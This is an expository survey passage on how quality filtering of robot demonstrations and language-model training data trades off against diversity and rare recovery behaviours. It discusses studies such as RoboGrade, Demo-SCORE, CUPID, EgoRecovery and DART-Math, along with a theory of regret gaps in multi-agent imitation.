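Filtering a language model's outputs usually changes their quality and variety together, which makes it hard to tell how much the lost variety mattered. Robotics researchers can vary the two separately, either by scripting demonstrations that all complete the task but follow more or less varied paths, or by keeping the amount of data fixed and changing only its quality.

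### A measure of how varied the paths are

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, took the first approach. A robot arm's recorded paths differ partly because the objects stand in different places, which has nothing to do with how the demonstrator chose to approach them. Their measure removes such differences in four steps:

1. Split each demonstration at events such as the gripper closing, and keep only the parts in which the arm moves freely through space.
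2. Describe each of these paths by 50 evenly spaced points.
3. Shift and rotate the path so that it ends at the origin, as seen from the target object.
4. Divide by the distance between start and end, so that a long and a short reach of the same shape look identical.

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers. Let $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these lists, which give the variance along each independent direction, and let $p_j$ be each eigenvalue's share of the total. The geometric entropy is

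$$H_G = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j.$$

The first term grows when the paths vary in more independent ways, and the second grows when the paths are farther apart. One direction with a variance of 4 gives the same result as two directions with a variance of 1 each.

The measure stabilizes with only 50 to 100 demonstrations, so one can compute it before training anything. But because it depends only on the covariance, it gives the same value for two tight bundles of paths as for a continuous spread with the same covariance. These might affect a learner very differently, since averaging the two bundles may produce a path that no demonstrator took.

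### Success rises with variety, then falls

For the main experiment, a motion planner produced demonstrations of two simulated tasks: stacking one cube on another, and inserting a peg into a hole with less than a centimeter of clearance. On its way to the target, the arm had to pass through a waypoint on a circle above it. A wider circle made the paths more varied, unless the waypoint always lay in the same direction. These are the values for the stacking task, with the radius in the simulator's units:

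| Radius of the circle | Direction of the waypoint | $H_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.90 |
| 0.05 | always the same | 2.91 |
| 0.05 | random | 3.18 |
| 0.10 | always the same | 3.00 |
| 0.10 | random | 3.67 |

Luo and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, using Diffusion Policy, a common method that turns random noise into actions step by step. On both tasks, success tended to rise with $H_G$ up to a point and then fall. With more demonstrations, the peak came at lower variety. Success fell more sharply after the peak on peg insertion, where the policies came close to their best results with a moderate amount of data.

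They also used the stacking data to fine-tune $\pi_{0.5}$, a large robot model already trained on many other tasks. Its success fell more or less steadily as variety increased, with no initial rise.

Tests on a real arm produced similar results. Three people collected 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes peaked at an $H_G$ of about 3.3, while success at putting a toy in a basket and at opening a drawer declined as variety increased from the lowest level. Each policy had only 40 test attempts, over three training runs, so small differences between levels are uncertain.

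Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to coverage. If all demonstrations follow nearly the same path, a policy that starts slightly off that path or drifts from it has no example of what to do. Varied paths cover the surrounding space. A larger data set already covers more starting positions, and a pretrained model already provides some coverage, so both need less variety in the paths.

They attribute the fall to ambiguity. Demonstrators sometimes went left and sometimes right, and nothing in the robot's camera image indicates which to choose. A policy may then switch between the two approaches partway, or blend them. Methods that predict one action by minimizing squared error are especially prone to blending, because their best prediction is the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrators steer one unit left around a post and half steer one unit right, the average goes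 straight into the post. Methods such as Diffusion Policy can represent both options, but in these experiments they still did worse when the paths varied too much.

Both explanations fit the curves, but so do others. A wider circle makes the path more roundabout, so some of the fall may come from poorer demonstrations rather than more varied ones. Averaging all the waypoints would do little harm in this setup, since their average lies directly above the target. Switching between approaches, or having too few examples of each, seems a more likely cause.

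Luo and colleagues use the term "task mastery" for how well the learner handles the task, given its data and any earlier training. They suggest estimating it by training a policy on demonstrations with little variety. More varied paths are likely to hurt performance if that policy succeeds often, and to help if it often fails. The idea can therefore be tested on new tasks, where the effect of variety isn't yet known.

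### Clean demonstrations help most when data are scarce

In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data fixed and varied its quality. They scored each attempt at a task from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5 points and loses 0.5 for minor harm, such as bumping something or dropping an object without breaking it, or 2 for severe harm. It also loses 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for three or more. An incomplete task starts at 4 times the fraction of subtasks achieved and can lose a further point if the robot can no longer finish. When two people compared pairs of recordings, the score matched their judgments 80% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time.

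For the selection experiment, a pretrained robot model made 1,926 simulated attempts to place an object in a basket. The researchers added disturbances such as pushing, shaking and opening the gripper too early, and 79% of the attempts still succeeded. They then built three kinds of training set: random attempts, random successes, and the attempts with the highest scores. More than half of the random successes included harm or a retry. The top-scored sets contained only successes with at least 4.5 points, and about 70% of them had the full 5 points.

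Failed attempts last longer, so the researchers matched the sets by number of recorded frames rather than number of attempts. They trained a behavior-cloning policy from scratch on each set, for the same number of updates. The table shows the share of test attempts that succeeded and the share with at least one harmful event.

| Frames | Success: random | Success: successes only | Success: top-scored | Harm: random | Harm: successes only | Harm: top-scored |
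|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 83.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | 91.4% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

With 12,000 frames, the top-scored set had a success rate 12.7 percentage points higher and a harm rate 15.3 points lower than the random set. With 47,000 frames, the differences were 0.2 and 0.3 points, too small to matter in a test of 200 scenes. Success could hardly rise further by then, but harm was also almost the same for both sets, even though it could have fallen much further.

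Compared with the sets of random successes, the top-scored sets reduced harm more clearly than they raised success. At the smallest size, harm was 8.2 points lower and success was 4.5 points higher. The policies trained on those top-scored sets also closed the gripper 38% less often, which suggests fewer repeated grasps.

The test scenes had new object positions, but Navasardyan and colleagues mention no disturbances during testing, so the experiment probably favors clean demonstrations. The pushes and shaking caused many of the errors in the data, and therefore also produced examples of recovery from errors, which the next section discusses. Those examples are less useful to a policy tested without disturbances.

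### Selecting demonstrations by the policy's own results

A human demonstrator may succeed with a technique that a robot can't reproduce. Two methods therefore evaluate demonstrations by the results of running a policy trained on them.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, introduced Demo-SCORE for data in which every demonstration succeeds, so that a filter on success would keep everything. The method first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and records its attempts at several stages of training. A small classifier then learns to predict, from a single state, whether the attempt it came from succeeded. The method keeps a demonstration with $T$ states if the average prediction exceeds a cutoff:

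$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success} \mid s_t) > \gamma.$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's estimate, and $\gamma$ is the average of $q$ over the states in the attempts used to train the classifier. To avoid overfitting to one version of the policy, the researchers train a classifier on each earlier stage and choose the one that best predicts the results of the last stage.

On a simulated task with a square peg, Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture of sources. Average success over six mixtures rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. Adding the policy's own successful attempts to the data, without removing any demonstrations, raised average success to 88.2%, more than half of the gain from Demo-SCORE. However, this alternative needs more recorded attempts. With 10 per stage instead of 100, it reached 81.6%, while Demo-SCORE reached 92.0%.

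On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, Demo-SCORE raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, but it tended to remove whole techniques. Most of the demonstrations it discarded for picking up a strawberry approached from above rather than from the side, and most of those it discarded for picking up a marker pen gripped the edge of the cap.

Chen and colleagues note that a technique can fail either because robots reproduce it poorly or because the data contain too few examples to learn it from. Both count as failures when a classifier is trained on the results, so the filter may remove a good technique only because it was rare. In that case, adding examples would be a better remedy than applying a cutoff. The researchers also warn that their method may reduce the range of states covered by the policy's training data. They recommend it only for the final stage of training on a particular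 task, not for pretraining, where a wider range may help.

The other method, CUPID, from Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimates how the policy's expected result would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. For a demonstration $\xi$, the estimate is

$$\Psi(\xi) = E_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

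where $\tau$ is an attempt by the policy, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The term $\Psi_a$ measures how much extra training weight on the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ would raise the log-probability of the policy's own action $a'$ in state $s'$. A demonstration thus scores well if it encouraged the actions in successful attempts, and badly if it encouraged those in failed ones. CUPID ranks the demonstrations by this score and keeps as many as the user asks for. Estimating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy.

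Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with DemInf, which estimates quality from the data alone, on three simulated tasks with demonstrations of mixed quality. DemInf kept the demonstrations that human raters had labeled best, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. Human ratings therefore don't fully predict how useful a demonstration is for training.

In one of their real-robot tasks, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. The demonstrators slid the bin two-thirds of the time and picked it up and placed it the other third, but the policy trained on all the demonstrations only ever slid it. The researchers then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin. The robot couldn't see the change, which made sliding unreliable, and this policy failed every time.

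CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, which raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. DemInf gave low scores to many of the pick-and-place demonstrations because their motions varied more. A version of CUPID with an added quality score also gave them low scores, although it had performed best on the simulated tasks. The policy still slid the bin after filtering with either DemInf or this version of CUPID.

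A second task, pulling a book from a shelf, could be done with two techniques, and most demonstrations of one happened to have a white background. The policy learned to choose its technique partly by the background, and it succeeded 44% of the time. After CUPID removed demonstrations that reinforced this link, success rose to 84%. In both tasks, selecting demonstrations by results made the data more balanced.

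CUPID can still leave gaps in coverage because it scores each demonstration separately. Ten near-copies of one useful demonstration all receive high scores, although the tenth adds little. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that CUPID ignores such interactions between demonstrations. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that a simple use of the same kind of score tends to select redundant state-action pairs and cover the possible states poorly.

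### Data size and the cost of a cutoff

Navasardyan and colleagues compared sets of equal size, which excludes the effect of losing data to a cutoff, but comparing across rows of their results gives a rough estimate. Training on the 12,000 top-scored frames led to 95.9% success, against 91.4% for 24,000 random frames, and less harm. Training on 47,000 random frames led to 99.0% success, so the policy trained on the smaller, cleaner set failed about four times as often. If anything, this comparison understates the loss from a cutoff, because the researchers chose the top-scored frames from the whole pool of 1,926 attempts. A collection of only 47,000 frames would offer fewer good ones to choose from.

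How much filtering harms a policy depends on the task as well as the number of demonstrations. Agia and colleagues had 300 demonstrations for each simulated task. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best results. For placing a square nut on a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, even though raters considered some of the demonstrations poor.

A strict cutoff may also remove variety when a policy would benefit from more of it. Filtering shrinks the data set and often makes its paths more alike, but in Luo and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on less data did best with more varied paths. The risk is smaller for a large pretrained model, since such a model did best with uniform paths. This prediction comes from experiments that varied the paths directly, and it needs to be tested on filtered data.

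Navasardyan and colleagues think random selection may have caught up at 47,000 frames because diversity matters more with more data. Luo and colleagues found the opposite for path shapes. Navasardyan and colleagues' explanation is also hard to assess because the RoboGrade experiment did not measure diversity, and a larger random set contains more clean attempts as well as more varied ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating variety as a single quantity. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, distinguish it from density, meaning enough similar demonstrations of each behavior for a policy to learn it reliably. On harder tasks, small sets selected for maximum variety sometimes did worse than random ones, probably because each behavior had too few examples. Selecting for variety helped only with larger sets, and harder tasks required larger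 sets. Some variety can therefore help when demonstrations are few, even though maximizing it can hurt.

Most of these experiments tested policies under conditions similar to those in the data, where losing a strategy does little harm as long as another one works. The bin task is an exception. CUPID gave higher scores to demonstrations of picking the bin up because it computed those scores from attempts with the altered bin. If the researchers had filtered the data before altering the bin, sliding would have looked reliable, and a strict cutoff could have removed picking up, the only strategy that later worked, without lowering the success rate at the time.

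## Rare behaviors that a filter can remove

In the bin task, a third of the demonstrations showed the strategy that later proved essential, so a filter would have had to discard many examples to eliminate it. A filter can much more easily remove a behavior that appears in only a few demonstrations. Recovery behavior, the actions that bring an episode back on course after an error or disturbance, is especially vulnerable because it appears only in episodes where something has gone wrong. Those episodes tend to take longer, earn less reward or fail, so they get low scores even if the recovery was skillful.

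### The chance that no example survives

Suppose 10 of 500 demonstrations contain a recovery, and such demonstrations pass the cutoff 1% of the time. If each one passes or fails independently, the chance that none survives is

$$(1-0.01)^{10} \approx 0.904.$$

The table shows how this chance depends on the pass rate. The last column gives how many recoveries the original data would need for a 90% chance of keeping at least one.

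| Pass rate of demonstrations with a recovery | Chance that none of 10 survives | Recoveries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 230 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 45 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 22 |
| 25% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 |

The last row shows the effect of discarding half the data at random. At least one of ten examples would almost certainly survive that cut, so the main problem is rarity combined with low scores, rather than rarity alone. If recoveries appear in 2% of demonstrations and only 1% of those demonstrations pass the filter, one would have to collect 11,500 demonstrations to be fairly confident of keeping a single recovery, which is unlikely to be enough to learn from.

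Filtering by demonstrator can make a rare behavior more likely to be lost. If all ten recoveries come from one clumsy demonstrator who has a 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance of losing all ten is 99%, because the filter keeps or drops them together.

### Why the average score may not reveal the loss

Suppose a robot drops an object in 2% of test runs. A policy trained on all the data completes 80% of the runs without a drop and half of the runs with one. A policy trained on the filtered data completes 90% of the runs without a drop and none of the runs with one. The average success rate rises from 79.4% to 88.2%, although the robot has lost the ability to recover from a drop.

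A small test may not include the relevant situation. With 40 runs, the chance that no drop occurs is 45%. The filtered policy may also drop things less often, which would make up for some of the loss, but it can't prevent outside disturbances, such as a person moving the object. To measure recovery, testers have to cause errors on purpose or start some runs in a state where something has already gone wrong.

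### Robots that have seen only clean successes

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained real robots on four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and sweeping a table. For each task, they tested every policy 20 times from the normal starting state and 20 times from a failed one. Some policies also learned from recordings of people doing the tasks by hand. The table shows average success rates.

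| Training data for each task | Normal starts | Failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries (full method) | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Adding human successes raised the policy's score on normal starts by 7.5 points, but it still failed all 80 attempts from failed starts. Testing only normal starts would have shown steady progress. Adding 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate on failed starts to 52.5%.

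The researchers collected the successes and recoveries separately instead of filtering a dataset, but a filter that keeps only clean successes would leave much the same data as in the first row. Adding the recoveries also doubled the amount of robot data, and the researchers did not compare this with adding 50 more robot successes, so part of the gain on normal starts may come from having more data. The failed starts resembled those in the recovery demonstrations, so the results don't show that the robots could handle a new kind of failure.

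A filter based only on whether the task was eventually completed can keep recoveries. A filter that favors clean execution is more likely to remove them. Under RoboGrade's score, for instance, an episode with one dropped object and one retry gets 4 points, too few for that study's top-scored sets.

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie et al., 2026) found that successful demonstrations can be nearly useless if they are too uniform. Its coding agent studies a pretrained robot model's failed runs in simulation, then writes programs that finish the task from the point where a run went wrong. The successful executions become training data, but the programs produce smooth, repetitive motions. A policy trained on the raw trajectories had a 0% success rate, probably because its own small errors soon took it to states that no trajectory covered.

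The researchers therefore ran the programs again while disturbing the arm. The disturbance $\eta_t$ at step $t$, apart from a limit on its size, was

$$\eta_t = 0.85\,\eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-0.85^2}\;\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. Most of each disturbance carries over to the next step, so the arm drifts off course instead of just trembling, and the program has to steer it back. Only successful runs entered the training data, but many of these now contained small corrections.

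The noise helped bring success to 81%, and removing frames in which the robot barely moved raised it to 89%. A final filter then removed 10 of the 120 trajectories, and success rose to 95%. Filtering and broad coverage can therefore work together, at least if the coverage comes first. The final filter removed trajectories whose actions the original model predicted unusually badly, on the theory that they would be hard for that model to learn from, and did not estimate their value. Such a filter could also remove an unfamiliar but useful recovery, though that evidently did little harm here.

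Teng and colleagues also compared their full method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which used only the robot model's own successful runs. On ten tasks from one simulator, success rose from 79.4% to 81.4% with rejection sampling and to 87.8% with the full method. On ten tasks from another simulator, it rose from 80.4% to 85.2% with rejection sampling and to 90.6% with the full method. On three further tasks, the original model never succeeded, so there were no successful runs for rejection sampling to use, while the full method reached 30.0%. The full method used the repairs as well as the successful runs, so it also had more data.

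### A filter that rewards deviations

Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, built a filter that favors recoveries. Starting from one human demonstration of a two-armed task, such as flipping a large box, a simulator produces many variations, and the method keeps those that succeed. It then scores each one by its distance $d_t$ from the original demonstration at each step:

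$$R = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[1-\max(0,\,r_{\min}-d_t)-\max(0,\,d_t-r_{\max})\Big].$$

The score is highest when a trajectory's distance from the demonstration stays between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. It is lower for trajectories that hardly differ from the demonstration and for those that stray so far that few others recovered from there. The limits are a low and a high percentile of the successful variations' largest deviations. A further step selects a varied subset and drops near-duplicates, which made up 11% to 22% of the trajectories.

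On four simulated tasks, policies trained on this data succeeded 78% to 97% of the time, compared with 38% to 70% for policies trained only on the demonstrated motion moved to new object positions. Without the step that selects for variety, success fell on all four tasks, and generating more trajectories did not reliably help. Dai and colleagues did not test the scoring rule separately, so its contribution is unclear.

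### Hard problems with no accepted answer

For language models, the rare items at risk include correct answers to hard problems. Suppose a developer samples $k$ answers to every problem, and each answer to problem $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$. The expected number of accepted answers and the chance of having none are

$$E[n_i] = k\,p_i, \qquad P(n_i = 0) = (1-p_i)^k.$$

With eight samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 7.2 accepted answers on average. A problem that it solves 2% of the time contributes 0.16 on average and has an 85% chance of contributing none. Any technique needed only for the harder problem will be almost absent from the training data.

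*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a data set of answers generated by GPT-3.5. It examined the answers that rejection sampling had produced for the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems that people had sorted into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no accepted answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the accepted answers.

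Many of these problems were probably not out of reach. On a sample of 500 MATH test problems, a model with 7 billion parameters found at least one correct answer to 90% of them when it had somewhat more than 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues therefore used that model to build two less biased data sets:

- **Equal numbers:** the model keeps sampling until each problem has 40 accepted answers. This takes $40/p_i$ samples on average, or 2,000 for a problem with a 2% success rate.
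- **More for harder problems:** the number of accepted answers is proportional to the model's failure rate on the problem, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem.

A cap on the number of samples ends the search on problems the model hardly ever solves. The table compares four models after training on ordinary rejection-sampled data or on either of these two sets. All three data sets had about 590,000 examples, and the scores are average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

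| Model | Ordinary sampling | Equal numbers | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, but the stronger ones gained only about 1. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of the relevant skills in pretraining. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests, favoring hard problems lowered the accuracy of all four models by 0.6 to 1.4 points compared with ordinary sampling.

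Tong and colleagues also tried adding just one accepted answer for each problem that lacked one. This barely improved accuracy on the MATH test, which suggests that hard problems need several examples each. A filter that keeps only one example of each rare behavior may therefore not preserve the skill. Building the two less biased data sets took about 150 million samples and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 processor, although developers can reuse the data for many models.

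*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that takes less compute. The model gets two attempts at every problem, then ten more at those it has not solved, then 100 more at those still unsolved. A problem with a 2% success rate has a 4% chance of an accepted answer after two attempts and a 90% chance after all 112. Easy problems use very little of the compute.

More attempts of the same kind may miss problems that a different search would solve. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) examined problems that a model had failed to solve in six random samples. Depending on the model and test, six deterministic searches with the same computing budget solved 10% to 29% of them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports that drawing half the training problems from the hardest group worked better than favoring easy or medium ones, and that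 favoring easy ones hurt results more on the harder tests.

Some developers still remove unsolved problems deliberately. The reinforcement learning selection method in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) drops every problem that the model fails in all its samples. This is reasonable because a model that never solves a problem gets no useful reward signal from it. But the model also gets no training on whatever those problems require, unless someone supplies a hint or a solution from elsewhere.

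### Training on mistakes and corrections

Filtering by correctness may also change how often a language model corrects itself. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyzes 6,000 worked solutions by one model to 60 competition problems. Incorrect solutions contained more backtracking, where the model revises an earlier step, and more bursts of backtracking near the end. A correctness filter will therefore tend to remove the solutions with the most backtracking. Losing much of this backtracking may do no harm, since a burst of revisions near the end often means that the model is stuck.

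Supervised fine-tuning can reduce useful and useless backtracking alike. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a model backtracked 24.2 times per solution before training and 14.4 times after supervised fine-tuning, even though its solutions were 17% longer. The drop occurred on both correct and incorrect attempts. Reinforcement learning left the number almost unchanged, at 23.9. The experiment compared training methods, not filters, so it doesn't show that the choice of demonstrations caused the drop.

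Some researchers put mistakes back into the training data. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes solutions that contain one wrong step, followed by a special backtracking token and the correct continuation. The method uses a wrong step only if all the steps before it match a verified solution, which keeps the error local. The rest of the data consists of clean solutions and solutions with several corrections.

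A model must also learn to recover from the mistakes it notices. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) points out that an example ending in a decision to backtrack doesn't teach the model how to continue, so its training data also include what the model will see after backtracking (a short note about the failed attempt), followed by a valid next step.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested whether such data train better reasoners. They had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each problem twice and comment on its work in between. Half the examples began with a wrong answer. They compared training on these examples with training on accepted answers alone. Training on the examples with corrections gave equal or higher scores on all seven mathematics tests, but the difference was at most one point on five of them. On the other two, competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems, the scores were 16.7%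 against 10.0% and 52.5% against 42.5%.

The comparison favors the corrections in two ways. They came from about 10,000 problems, while the accepted answers came from about 5,000. They also taught the model to write much longer solutions (3.5 times as long as before training on one test), so some of the benefit may come from extra computation at test time. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off and compares models trained on search traces with models trained only on correct solutions in two structured games.

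### Agent filters that keep error correction

Agents that work in a command line constantly encounter errors such as failed installations and conflicting software versions. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping only successful records can remove the interactions that could teach a model to diagnose these problems. It also says that recoverable failures are underrepresented in current training data.

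The filter in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep records of agents recovering from errors. A language model checks whether the agent in each record changed its approach after an error, paid attention to the output, and kept trying when a command failed. The filter removes records in which the agent repeats the same command, makes only tiny changes to it, assumes success without checking, or gives up at the first obstacle. It keeps records in which the agent makes a mistake, finds the cause and switches to another tool.

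Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the 11,255 records that remained after this filter and a check for overlap with the tests. On one benchmark, the largest model's success rate rose from 12.2% to 29.1% with one attempt and from 20% to 45% with four. There is no sign of narrowing in these numbers, though four attempts are few. The researchers did not train a model on unfiltered records, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

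### Low-scored data also teach the errors

An episode with a recovery usually contains the error that made the recovery necessary, and behavior cloning copies both. Suppose a policy makes a serious error in a fraction $e$ of its runs and recovers from a fraction $r$ of those errors. It then fails in $e(1-r)$ of its runs. If a policy trained on clean data errs in 5% of runs and never recovers, a policy that recovers half the time does better only if it errs in fewer than 10% of runs. The case for clean data is stronger if errors cause harm even when the robot recovers, for example by breaking things.

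Recovery data can also disrupt ordinary work. Ge and colleagues' full method includes a gate, a part of the model that estimates whether a correction is needed and limits the recovery signal's influence when it isn't. When the signal was always on, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%.

The most detailed evidence on copied errors comes from Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They trained language models to fix software bugs. A weaker model, the student, starts each task, and after a random number of turns a stronger one, the expert, takes over. The expert inherits whatever mess the student has made, so the data show how to get out of it. The researchers kept only the episodes whose final code passed all the tests, and trained the student on the expert's turns alone:

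$$L = -\sum_{t \ge t_0} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $t_0$ is the turn at which the expert takes over. The state $s_t$ includes everything the student did earlier. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes without learning to repeat them.

Some passing episodes were still harmful. In these, the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. The researchers normally removed these episodes, which made up 8.5% of the episodes for the smaller student and 3.6% for the larger one. The table shows the share of bugs each student fixed, including when the researchers left the repetitive episodes in or trained on the student's turns as well. The two students took different tests, so their scores are not comparable.

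| Student | Before training | Full method | Repetitive episodes left in | Student's turns included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 13.3% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.2% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 31.8% |

With the repetitive episodes left in, the smaller student performed worse than before training, even though every episode had ended in success. Training on the student's own turns erased nearly all of the larger student's gain but made no difference to the smaller one. The evidence for leaving out the errors themselves therefore comes mainly from one model, although Liu, Huang and colleagues similarly excluded the first answer from their loss.

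These results support some filtering, but not a filter that keeps only clean demonstrations. The larger student fixed 39.0% of the bugs after training on 961 corrected episodes and 961 complete expert demonstrations, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert demonstrations alone.

The researchers could easily separate errors from corrections in this case because they knew when the expert had taken over. Ordinary recordings contain no such marker. Ge and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their recovery demonstrations after the error had happened, but they still had to label when each recovery ended.

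## Working with unfamiliar partners

When several players share a task, a player must recover from a partner's mistakes as well as their own. A weak partner creates situations that two strong players seldom meet, such as a blocked passage or a finished soup that nobody collects. Group filtering removes most episodes with weak partners, so it also removes most examples of how to respond to them. Demonstrator filtering keeps good players' responses to weak partners but drops the other players' styles of play.

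### Which partners stay in the data

Suppose players pair up at random, and let $p(j)$ be the share of partners who are of type $j$. Among the recorded actions of players of type $i$, group filtering changes the share that comes from games with partners of type $j$ to

$$p'(j \mid i) = p(j)\,\frac{P(v>c \mid i,j)}{P(v>c \mid i)},$$

where $v$ is the team's score and $c$ the cutoff. This is the pass-rate formula again, applied to partners instead of behaviors. Demonstrator filtering leaves the share at $p(j)$, because it keeps or drops all of a player's games together.

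If Franzmeyer and colleagues' 75 competent cooks and 25 saboteurs pair up at random, a competent cook meets a saboteur in about a quarter of games. If every competent pair outscores every mixed pair, a group filter that keeps the top half of games removes every game with a saboteur. With a demonstrator filter that keeps 50 competent cooks, about a quarter of their games still include a saboteur. The study's self-play scores could not show this difference.

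Examples of play with weak partners help only if the players kept by the filter responded well. In the narrow passage, the cooks who keep left do so even when their partner goes right. After demonstrator filtering, the partner still goes right in about 40% of their games, but all of those games end in a blocked passage, so the data contain no example of how to resolve the situation.

Player C in the four-player example shows the same problem. A filter that keeps the top three of the six games drops every game with D. A filter that keeps players A and B retains their games with D, but these scored only 4. Both filters drop C's actions in the game with D, which scored 7. A looser group filter that keeps the top four games would retain those actions, along with D's.

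A policy must also distinguish between types of partner. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that differences in timing, hesitation and style appear only over a sequence of actions. A policy that receives only the current state may therefore learn an average of the responses to strong and weak partners, even if the data contain plenty of both.

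### Matching the expert exactly can still fail

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of what imitation can miss when other agents depart from the demonstrated behavior. In its setting, a mediator recommends actions to a group of agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers, and learns to do so from recordings of an expert mediator.

Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected reward when everyone follows the learner's advice $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma_E)$ the same for the expert's advice. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the learner replaces the expert:

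$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

Now let agent $i$ replace some recommended actions with others, according to a rule $\phi$, while everyone else obeys. The regret of the advice is the most that any agent can gain in this way:

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The regret gap is $R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$. If the most that any driver could save by ignoring the app is eight minutes under the new version and three under the old one, the regret gap is five minutes.

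Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is nearly as large as possible for the length of the game. Their proof uses a game in which two agents share all rewards. In the first state, the expert and the learner both recommend action $a_1$ to both agents, which leads down a path without rewards. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, the game enters a state that never appears in the expert's recordings. There, the expert would recommend $a_3$ to both agents, and as long as agent 2 complies, agent 1 cannot reach any reward. The learner recommends $a_1$ to both, so agent 1 can play $a_2$ again and enter a path with a reward of 1 per step. In a game of $H$ steps, the regret is zero for the expert and $H-2$ for the learner, although they give the same advice in every state that agents reach by following it.

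The learner fails in this game by giving an agent a reason to disobey its advice, not by lowering the team's score. Disobeying raises both agents' rewards. Applying the theorem to unfamiliar partners is an inference, because the theorem concerns strategic deviation from a mediator's advice, and a new partner may simply have different habits.

A small change to the rewards makes the game an example of that case. Suppose the usual path gives a reward of 1 per step, and the side state leads to the same reward only if both agents play $a_3$ there. A newcomer who habitually starts with $a_2$ and then plays $a_3$ does well with the expert but gets no reward with the learner. More recordings of the expert with its usual partner would not help, since they never include the side state.

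Part of the mathematics carries over more directly. Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from deviating into three differences:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma) = \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The last bracket is at most the value gap, and the middle one depends only on the expert. The first bracket compares the learner with the expert when both face the same deviating agent. The rule $\phi$ need not depend on the advice, so it can also describe a newcomer with fixed habits. In that case, the first bracket measures how differently the learner and the expert perform with the newcomer.

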